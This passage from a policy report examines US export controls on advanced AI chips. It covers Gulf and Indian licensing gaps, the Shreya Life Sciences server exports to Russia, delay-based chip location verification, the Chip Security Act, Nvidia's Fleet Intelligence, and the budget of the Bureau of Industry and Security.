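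### One large site or many small buyers

Large sites are still easier to inspect. If BIS licensed 35,000 Blackwell chips for the Gulf and they all went to one data center, an officer checking 60 random chips per buyer would make one trip and check 60 serial numbers. If 35 companies bought 1,000 chips each, the same check would take 35 trips and cover 2,100 serial numbers, along with 35 sets of invoices and owners.

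The hardware is also easier to count. A Blackwell rack with 72 chips weighs well over a tonne and is connected to liquid cooling, so removing one takes planning and leaves a visible gap. The 35,000 chips would fill 486 racks, which an officer could count in an afternoon, though the officer would have to open some to rule out dummies. It is still possible to move a whole rack, as happened with the sample rack that Gigabyte traced from Malaysia to Shanghai.

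A site of this size normally has guards, cameras and access logs, whereas a small reseller may keep servers in a rented warehouse. An American operator is also within BIS's reach, unlike a small foreign distributor. These are good reasons to approve eight large American companies and spend the officer's time elsewhere.

The advantage shrinks as the site grows, because a small share of a large site is still a lot of hardware. An officer would need about 300 random checks to reliably notice a loss of 1 percent, which at a campus with 500,000 chips is 5,000 chips, or about 70 racks. BIS would want a full count of the racks there, and electricity records to show whether they are running. An officer checking for remote use would have to search more contracts at an operator with thousands of customers than at a small one, although large operators usually keep better records.

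It also matters whether the operator is already American or the government only hopes it will become American. BIS says that G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. (Egan and colleagues give the date as April 10, but the rule's text has April 6.) BIS does not define the phrase. Moving the headquarters, senior managers and records to the United States would put G42 within reach of American courts. Registering a parent company in Delaware would change much less if the people who control the chips stayed in Abu Dhabi. In the meantime, sellers can supply both companies without a license for about nine months.

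### When the buyer's government is an ally

Licensing each sale separately requires officials to review the buyer each time. BIS expects the July rule to cut license applications by about 50 a year across all kinds of goods, and each would have been a chance to ask about a buyer. Under advance approval, BIS is left with the threat of withdrawing the approval. It has used this power against valuable partners, announcing in August 2025 that it would end the approvals under which Samsung and SK Hynix equipped their factories in China. Removing an Emirati government agency from the list would be much harder, because the United States depends on the UAE for more than trade.

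The most prominent reasons BIS gives for the July rule are political. It cites the UAE's help against Iran, its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign there, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, also says that the access followed the UAE's help in the campaign. BIS calls the country a regional leader in enforcing export controls but offers no figures on inspections or seizures. Military cooperation may be a good reason to trust a government's intentions, but it is little evidence that an operator's customer records are accurate.

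Private interests could also affect enforcement. BIS said it intends to look favorably on any license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that MGX had agreed to use a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto company for a $2 billion investment, shortly before the White House agreed to give the UAE access to the chips. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had explicitly traded one deal for the other. Even so, a BIS official who finds missing racks at a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon would have to report them to superiors with strong reasons to avoid a dispute.

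Deals between governments can also improve verification. An ally that wants more chips can order a reluctant company to admit inspectors, share customs records and prosecute smugglers. Singapore has offered similar help in the hope of keeping its access to chips, and the UAE has more to lose. Whether verification improves depends on whether the United States asks for this help and gets it in writing. If the terms for the Abu Dhabi cluster include inspection rights or reporting duties, the US and UAE governments have not published them.

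Saudi Arabia remains under the older system. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restored the license requirements for Group D:4, which still includes Saudi Arabia. The kingdom also has no list of approved parties. BIS can therefore add conditions to each license for Humain and refuse the next one if Humain does not meet them. On paper, this gives BIS more control over Humain than over G42, whose approval covers any number of chips until April 2027.

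## India and its neighbors

Exports of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia need a license because the country is in Country Group D:4. BIS removed India from that group in January 2011 as part of a new partnership between the US and Indian governments, so an Indian-owned company can still buy thousands of the chips without anyone applying for a license. Bloomberg reported that a Mumbai drug distributor bought more than a thousand AI servers in 2024 and sent them to Russia.

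### Which countries need a license

BIS requires a license for destinations in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and since November 2026 for the United Arab Emirates and the five countries it added that month. Its table of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, lists Pakistan in Group D and leaves out Sri Lanka.

| Country | Group that matters | License for the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| India | A:2 and A:5 | No |
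| Bangladesh | None | No |
| Sri Lanka | None | No |
| Pakistan | D:4 | Yes; BIS presumes approval for most buyers |
| Afghanistan | D:5 | Yes; BIS presumes denial |

The export control country groups are older than the AI chip controls, and India was removed from D:4 for reasons unrelated to computing. A January 2011 BIS rule took India out of D:2, D:3 and D:4, added it to A:2 and removed nine Indian organizations from the Entity List. India later joined Group A:5, which according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana made a license exception available for many other controlled goods. BIS extended the AI chip requirement to D:4 in 2023, so it covered Pakistan but not India.

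The UAE is now in A:5 too, but AI chip exports there still require a license, unlike exports to India. Under the country groups, a private company in Karachi faces looser rules on paper than one in Singapore, but BIS has put dozens of Pakistani companies on the Entity List over nuclear and missile work, and those companies have little chance of a license.

Bangladesh and Sri Lanka have drawn almost no attention. Few companies in either country could run hundreds of AI servers, so a large order from Dhaka or Colombo should make a seller suspicious. But a smuggler who used to order through a Malaysian front company now has a reason to set one up in Bangladesh or Sri Lanka instead.

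The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered all of these countries, and it left India off the list of 18 close partners. In КУПУЙ!'s *Why did US exclude India from unrestricted access to AI chips?* (2025), Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, pointed to reports that Indian companies had aided Russia's war and to a perception that India has weaker technology controls than some countries on the list.

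### The servers sent to Russia

The Mumbai company is Shreya Life Sciences. Using trade records from ImportGenius and NBD, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, found that Shreya exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Specifications were available for 998 of them, and all had H100s. Each server holds eight chips, so the 998 servers contained about 8,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of roughly 127 million. That is more than ten times the limit that BIS later set for Chinese companies renting from a foreign data center.

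TechSpot reports an average price of $260,000 per server, for a total of about $290 million, which most press accounts round to $300 million. The servers had come to India from Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reports that Shreya imported 1,407 servers from there, and that shipping documents exist for more than 800. If everything it sent to Russia came from that stock, 296 servers are unaccounted for. They may have stayed in India or gone to Russia after August.

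The figures are hard to reconcile with another estimate from the same months. Unnamed officials told Fortune (2024) that India's exports to Russia of restricted goods, such as microchips and machine tools, passed $60 million in both April and May and reached $95 million in July. Shreya's servers alone would average $58 million a month. Either one drug distributor accounted for most of these exports, or the officials were not counting the servers. In the second case, even governments watching India closely had missed the largest item.

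Shreya's history could have alerted a careful seller. The company started in Moscow in 1995 and began shipping technology in September 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to *Bloomberg* (Euromaidan Press, 2024). It borrowed $86 million from the Moscow bank Promsvyazbank between 2011 and 2013, as The Decoder notes. Its first Russian customers for electronics included the trading companies Lanprint and Silkway. After the United States sanctioned both, Shreya sold to two others, Main Chain and I.S LLC, which were not on the US sanctions list when Bloomberg published its report.

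Trade records show what an exporter declared and who was to receive the goods, but not who runs the servers in Russia. Shreya had little reason to disguise the goods, though, because it could regard the trade as lawful in India. These records are therefore more believable than the export papers in the American smuggling cases.

### Whether the shipments broke the law

US law treats the two legs of the journey separately. The servers needed no license for their destination when they went from Malaysia to India. In 2024 the foreign direct product rule might not have covered that leg unless the seller knew that the servers would go on to Russia. Shipping them from India to Russia was a reexport to a restricted country and required a license, which BIS would almost certainly have refused. Unless Shreya had one, the shipment to Russia broke US law.

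The seller's liability depends on what it knew or should have found out. At the average price, 1,407 servers cost about $366 million, an unusually large order for a distributor of medicines. BIS already listed orders that don't fit the customer's business as a red flag. Dell had stopped selling directly in Russia in February 2022, and the trade data doesn't show that Dell or Nvidia knew where the servers were going.

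Indian law is less clear. Several press accounts call the exports legal because India has not joined the Western sanctions, but Indian exporters must also comply with India's own controls. These cover goods on the SCOMET list, India's list of goods with military uses, according to NASSCOM's *Elements of an Effective Internal Compliance Programme*. India belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on a common list of such goods. The United States adopted its AI chip thresholds on its own, so they are not on the common list. But that list does include very fast computers, so a server with eight H100s might need an Indian permit.

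Goods that are not on the list can also need permission. According to the Indian law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, permission is required if the government has notified the exporter in writing, or if the exporter knows or has reason to believe that the goods might end up in weapons of mass destruction, missiles or military use. A company sending thousands of AI chips to little-known Russian traders in wartime might have reason to believe that the chips could end up in military use. Proving this would require evidence about the Russian buyers, and the Indian government would have to want to bring the case.

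The US Treasury Department added Shreya and more than a dozen other Indian companies to its sanctions list on October 30, 2024, three days after Bloomberg's report. Because of the listing, a BIS rule from that March also requires a license to send Shreya anything subject to the EAR. India's foreign ministry said it understood that the sanctioned companies had not violated Indian law, and added that the government was making companies aware of export control rules. Shreya did not respond to an invitation to comment from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

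GZERO Media questioned what recourse the United States would have, since US sanctions do not bind India. The Treasury listing provides some recourse, because it did not require the cooperation of an Indian court and can cut a company off from American suppliers and the dollar. But it came two months after the last recorded shipments.

### How US officials arrange visits in India

The International Trade Administration's *India Country Commercial Guide* warns that BIS can also check shipments to India that needed no license. The extension of the foreign direct product rule to every destination helps BIS do this, because a Malaysian-built server in Mumbai is now subject to the EAR even if sending it there required no license.

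End-use visits in India follow a September 2004 arrangement between the Commerce Department and India's foreign ministry, made a few months after a similar exchange of letters with China. The fullest public assessment is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for India Should Continue to Be Closely Monitored* (2007). The auditors concluded that the arrangement, which was supposed to strengthen controls, limited the usefulness of the checks. They gave their reasons only in a classified appendix.

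The auditors' unclassified findings show that checks on private companies generally took place on time, while those on the Indian government and its affiliates were sometimes late. BIS canceled two pre-license checks in which a government organization had failed to cooperate, when it should have graded them unfavorable. The auditors also found that BIS was not choosing its post-shipment verifications in a way that would help show whether diversion was occurring.

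Some delays began in the United States. The auditors reviewed 24 licenses for India that required exporters to tell BIS when the goods had shipped, so that BIS could arrange a visit. Eleven exporters sent the documents late, by between 12 and 1,158 days, and BIS started eight verifications more than 100 days after shipment. For comparison, Shreya's recorded exports to Russia lasted about 150 days in total.

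The audit is almost twenty years old, and private companies now matter more for AI chips than the space and nuclear organizations that worried BIS then. If visits to private companies are still as easy to arrange, BIS might have quickly gained access to Shreya's servers. The check would also have been easy, because 1,111 of the 1,407 servers were gone, and an officer who picked three serial numbers at random would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. It would have been harder for BIS to know in time that a drug distributor was worth visiting.

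End-use checks in the region would fall mainly to one person. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists a single post in New Delhi, whose officer provides information on trade controls in India and Pakistan. The officer is a BIS special agent temporarily appointed to the Commerce Department's foreign service. The page names no office for Bangladesh or Sri Lanka.

### Chips, data centers and trade talks since 2025

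India has become a more important customer since Shreya's exports. In late 2025 Google announced a $15 billion investment in an AI data center hub in the state of Andhra Pradesh, and Microsoft announced a $17.5 billion investment in India. In February 2026 the United States and India published a framework for a trade agreement under which they expect to trade more AI chips and other data center equipment. That month India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries working to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

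S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's electronics ministry, said US officials assured India at the group's June summit in Washington that they would not cut off technology once they had provided it (ETV Bharat, *Assured That Access To AI Tech Once Provided Will Not Be Cut-Off*, 2026). The immediate worry was access to AI models. Financial Express' *Pax Silica Summit* reports that the Commerce Department had just told the AI company Anthropic to restrict foreigners' use of two new models. Requiring a license for future chips would not literally break the promise, but Indian officials would probably think it violated the promise's spirit.

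India has meanwhile been asking exporters to police themselves. On July 14, 2025, the day Malaysia began requiring export permits for American AI chips, India's foreign trade directorate (DGFT) asked industry to comment on a draft compliance program for goods on the SCOMET list (*Trade Notice No. 07/2025-26*, 2025). India published a new edition of its export control handbook in January 2026. The program and handbook may help honest exporters, but neither creates a permit requirement for AI chips like Malaysia's.

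### Verification without a license

BIS's cheapest improvement would be to search the kind of trade data the reporters used. Each month, an analyst could look for companies that import AI servers into India and either have no obvious use for them or also export them. If BIS had noticed Shreya's first exports in April 2024, it could have warned Dell and asked for a visit before the remaining four months of shipments. The method depends on honest declarations, though, and if India banned the trade, smugglers would have a reason to mislabel servers.

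BIS could also require sellers to report shipments. It already does so for sales to American-owned buyers in the five countries it added in November 2026, and could extend the requirement to any sale to India of more than, say, 50 servers. Sellers would not have to wait for permission, but the New Delhi officer would have names, addresses and quantities. The report would have to be due before delivery to be useful. A revised arrangement with the foreign ministry could set deadlines for visits and let officers read serial numbers.

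The headquarters requirement and the limit on renting to Chinese companies already apply in India. Neither would have stopped the sale to Shreya, which had its headquarters in Mumbai and was not buying for a data center. The controls on knowingly supplying Russia did apply, but they could have stopped the sale only if the seller had asked questions that revealed the goods were going there.

### What a license would add and cost

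If exports of AI servers to India had required a license in 2024, a seller would have had to tell BIS that Shreya, a medicine distributor, wanted 1,407 of them. A visit to Mumbai could have established whether Shreya had anywhere to run them. Shreya might have found a more plausible buyer to name on the application, as prosecutors say smugglers did in Thailand, but a reexport on this scale would have been harder to arrange.

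In *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the Hindustan Times asked Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, whether India's absence from the five-country list made it look like a more trusted place for data centers than Southeast Asia. He replied that the question for India has so far been more about whether it has the electricity and facilities to host the chips than about transshipment. That is a reasonable account of trade with China, the main target of the November rule, but it overlooks Shreya, whose alleged exports were worth more than half of the $510 million surge in the New York case. BIS put Brazil on the list without any comparable public case.

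The commercial objections date from the AI Diffusion Rule. Das Gupta's *US restrictions on exports of AI chips likely to hurt India* reports a warning from Ashok Chandak, who heads an Indian electronics industry association, that American companies would gain an advantage over Indian ones in building data centers. A license requirement that exempted American-owned buyers, as the one for the five countries does, would have the same effect. Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, estimated that India would need about 25,000 chips at first, and warned that limits on imports might deter Microsoft and Google. His argument concerns caps, which a license requirement need not include. The main drawback of a license requirement would be delay, which could be considerable if BIS, with a single officer in New Delhi, wanted a visit before every large sale.

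Diplomatic friction is harder to reduce. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule partly because it did not want to put friendly countries in a second tier, and India would be the most prominent country to return to one. India would find a reporting duty easier to accept. The duty would also give BIS records to check, provided that India helped trace chips sent on to other countries. India is a rival of China and might help trace servers sent to Shanghai. It may be less willing to help with exports to Russia, an old partner. When foreign envoys raised exports of restricted goods to Russia in 2024, they got little response.

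## Location verification and the Chip Security Act

A reporting duty would give the BIS officer in New Delhi an address, but someone would still have to go there to see whether the servers had stayed. Location verification would allow part of that check to be done over the internet. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. The act would have BIS require location verification or another way of tracking exported chips.

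### Timing a chip's reply

The method that has drawn the most support measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the 2025 smuggling estimate, describes it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It relies on "landmark" servers, which are trusted machines at known locations. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, with a digital signature so that the chip can ignore requests from strangers.
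2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The landmark uses the matching public key to confirm which chip replied.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The number is new each time, so nobody can record an old reply and play it back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to travel both ways:

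maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

Suppose a Malaysian company has declared that its servers are in Johor, and a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from one of the chips in 10 milliseconds. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there. A relay computer in Johor would not help a smuggler, because it would still have to fetch the signature from the chip in China. Because an operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up, a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is inconclusive, since it could come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Johor.

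The same reply would not show that the servers are in the declared building, or even in Malaysia, since Singapore and Jakarta are also within 1,000 km. Moving the servers to Jakarta would be a reexport that needs a license. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur received a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 400 km, which would rule out Jakarta but not Singapore.

Location checks need to be more precise near borders. Hanoi is about 135 km from China, so a landmark there could confirm that a chip was in Vietnam only if the chip's reply arrived in under 1.35 milliseconds. Each extra millisecond of delay in the network or the chip adds 100 km to the estimated distance. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, is the most detailed recent assessment. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool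 Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's accuracy figure as about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That would be enough to confirm that a chip in Hanoi was in Vietnam, but not a chip in a border-town warehouse.

GPS would be more precise than delay-based checks, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data center walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think tank paper, concludes that delay-based checks are hard to falsify and precise enough to be useful for export controls.

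The weakest point is the secret key. Anyone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer in Johor, which would then respond to location checks in place of a chip running in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. Even with ordinary keys, a smuggler would have to attack chips one by one, which is harder than moving a label. The dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the New York case could not have replied to a location check.

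### What the Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 15, 2025, with three other Republicans and four Democrats, including Bill Foster, a former physicist. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, names Senator Tom Cotton as the lead sponsor of the Senate companion.

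The bill has changed a good deal since then. A detailed later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June, would make the Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country the Secretary names. Chips already installed abroad would apparently be exempt until someone moved them again.

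Delay-based checks suit this purpose fairly well, because BIS would mainly need to know that a chip was not in China or Russia. But they are only one of four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic attestations by an American company, or by another company the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- delay-based checks through a trusted landmark
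- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that the chip has not been diverted

BIS could require different methods for different regions and companies. It might accept an attestation from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi but insist on delay-based checks for a new distributor in Thailand.

The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. The last column assumes that the Act becomes law in late December 2026 and keeps the June deadlines.

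| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible methods and their costs | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires the mechanisms | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed | Two years, then annually for three years | December 2028 for the first |
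| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Two years after an assessment | December 2030, after the first |

The original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, allows a year.

The duty to report problems became weaker too. The July 2025 draft would have required a license holder to tell BIS promptly if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. The March 2026 committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required BIS's final rule to include a duty to report failed checks. Under the June text, the rule "may" include one. Without that duty, a company could learn that 50 chips had stopped responding and not tell BIS.

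Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, since operators can prepare for a visit they expect, but BIS could require random or short-notice audits in the regulations.

The Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if other export control powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

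### The route through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, according to its press release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0 and lists the approval as the bill's last action, so the bill seems to have had no floor vote of its own.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the main package of changes to the Senate's version would include the act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the strongest chips to China, and the Match Act would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*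 (2026) reported on November 11 that all three were already in the Senate's version and that the Trump administration had not endorsed them. But *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) still described the Senate's chip export ban as a proposed amendment as of November 23, and noted that the House-passed version contained nothing comparable.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle in the negotiations when he gave his approval on December 3, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The three bills had changed little, and leaders expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it, but the Act's chances looked good because Congress has passed a defense bill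 every year for half a century.

### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

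In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for data center operators that can track the location of AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States, meaning newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to use the software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free and that Nvidia says more than 100,000 chips already use it. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites itself.

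TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system uses communication delays to judge whether chips are in authorized places. The system works with Nvidia's last three generations of chips, but TecnoAndroid reports a cryptographic check of the hardware's identity only for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The tool may therefore be weakest for the H100 and H200, the chips in most of the smuggling cases.

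The requirement also does not cover a drug distributor like Shreya or a reseller with a rented warehouse, because neither is a neocloud. An operator that has to install the program controls the server it runs on and could remove it. Nvidia would then have to notice that the program had stopped reporting and ask the operator, possibly a large customer, why.

Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will begin or exactly how it will verify locations during government audits, so outsiders would struggle to test the system's reliability. TecnoAndroid points out that the number of chips covered does not measure how well the tool detects diversion.

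CSET instead recommends making one party responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. That party could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, so Nvidia might still have to report on its own customers. But to avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. CSET also favors letting companies try several methods before BIS decides which to require.

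### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that hackers could exploit a mechanism meant to catch smugglers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that American government and military systems use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw could locate those chips or even disable them. The Center was criticizing the original Senate bill, which required officials to study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips.

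The June 2026 text no longer contains that instruction. It also exempts chips in the United States and does not call for hardware changes. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, goes too far when it claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The text says only that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require them. Still, a program that only answers a signed question is much less dangerous than one that accepts commands. The database of locations may be the more attractive target, since it would show a spy where the world's largest AI data centers keep their chips.

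**Foreign customers.** A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the Act would repeat Congress's 1998 mistake of putting commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

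The satellite precedent is a reasonable warning, but full munitions controls were a much heavier burden than a location check. Huawei's sales within China are also weak evidence about buyers in Malaysia or India, because the United States restricts what Nvidia can sell in China anyway. Some buyers may welcome the checks if they lead to faster licenses. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved. Under the June text, Commerce's report would have to include any recommendations for looser controls on chips with these mechanisms.

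**Offline chips.** Some data centers, especially those handling secret data, have no outside connection, so their chips cannot respond to remote location checks. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Act allows on-site audits instead, but the Act would then save no visits to those sites. Smugglers can also disconnect chips, and chips in storage are offline too. The H200s reportedly stored in crates in Hong Kong would not respond to a check whether or not anyone had resold some of them.

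The value of location verification depends on how BIS treats servers that stop responding. Suppose a million chips abroad sit in 125,000 servers, and 1 percent of the servers are off for repair in a given month. Those 1,250 servers would almost equal the number of end-use checks BIS completes in a year for all controlled goods. Most operators could explain a repair by email, and the June text would let the rule give them time to fix a fault before reporting it. But an operator could sell servers during that time and report them as broken.

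IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software system for verifying chip locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thought the necessary update would not be much work, and cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Two years after the IAPS estimate, CSET called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET's description seems more realistic for a working system, since less than $1 million could hardly cover staff to follow up on chips that don't respond.

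**Remote use.** Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* correctly points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Even a perfect location system would therefore not enforce the November rule on rented computing power, though it would help with smuggling, which is a separate violation.

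### Registries and rewards for informants

Location checks would compete for BIS's attention with two other ideas, a chip registry with random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

| Proposal | BIS labor it could save | BIS labor it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Routine visits to sites whose chips answer quickly | Following up silent chips; certifying whoever runs the landmarks |
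| Registry with random inspections | Time spent reconstructing who received which chips | Maintaining the registry; up to a few hundred visits a year |
| Whistleblower rewards | Some of the search for suspects | Sorting tips, investigating the good ones and deciding on rewards |

A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and declared location. Nvidia would make the first entry, and every seller after that would have to report the next owner. If a distributor sold 200 servers without reporting it, the registry would still show the distributor as the owner, and BIS could ask to see the servers. Inspectors would also have a list that did not come from the company they were visiting. The Chip Security Act would allow but not require the Secretary to keep such a record and to order chip designers, sellers and shippers to supply the information. Rehman argues that it should require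 one. IAPS suggested in 2024 that location checks would work better alongside a central registry.

Random inspections would let BIS estimate what share of registered chips is missing, which it can't do from its present checks because analysts pick companies that look risky. If BIS drew 300 chips at random from the registry and inspectors found them all, it could conclude that probably fewer than 1 percent of registered chips were missing. Even if every chip were at a different site, the 300 visits would equal about a fifth of the checks BIS already does each year. But most of the chips drawn would be in the largest data centers, and smugglers may prefer small companies, so BIS would also need to choose some companies at random. Inspectors would need permission to enter at short notice, which many governments might refuse.

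In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a BIS program to reward informants in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Rewards would reach people who know what inspectors can't see, such as a warehouse worker who repacked servers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in successful cases with penalties over $1 million. At those rates, a $20 million fine for an illegal $10 million sale would earn an informant $2 million to $6 million. An informant would get much less for reporting a front company with no money, so the program would work best against sellers and brokers with assets in the United States.

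An informant can direct an inspector to the right building, as the anonymous tip in Singapore led the police to the right companies. But someone has to read each tip and decide whether to pursue it. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than half of them from two people. Rewards would add to the backlog of leads that Kessler described in July unless BIS also hired people to investigate.

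## The budget and staff of the Bureau of Industry and Security

BIS needs more staff to follow up more tips and visit more warehouses, and Congress decides how many people it can pay. Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2024 and $235 million for fiscal 2026. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. By early December, Congress had not decided on that request, and BIS was running on temporary funding that expires on December 11.

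### Where the money has gone

BIS's budget roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, from about $94 million to $191 million, according to GAO's June 2025 report. After inflation, it grew 52 percent. Over the same period, funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but 104 of the 182 new ones went to an office that keeps foreign adversaries out of American technology supply chains, a job largely separate from export controls. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. Export Administration, which handles licenses, grew from 217 to 218, although BIS processed 53 percent more license applications in 2023 than in 2013.

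| Fiscal year | BIS budget | Enforcement budget | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| 2025, enacted | $191 million | $87 million | — |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | $192 million | 473 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

The 2024 figures and the 2026 request come from BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*. The enforcement figures for 2026 and 2027 come from Kessler's July testimony. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* gives $255 million for enforcement in 2027, but Kessler's figure of $301 million fits the total better. He described increases of $179 million for enforcement and about $32 million for Export Administration, which make up nearly all of the $215 million that BIS wants to add.

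BIS requested a $112 million increase for fiscal 2026, to $303 million, but received only $44 million of it. The House Appropriations Committee had proposed the full $303 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Three days later, Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reported that the Senate committee had approved only $211 million, and the final law was closer to that figure.

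The two committees are closer on fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide all $450 million. The committee approved it 32 to 28 on May 13, according to its press release *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), on November 12. It would give BIS about $414 million, or 76 percent more than in 2026.

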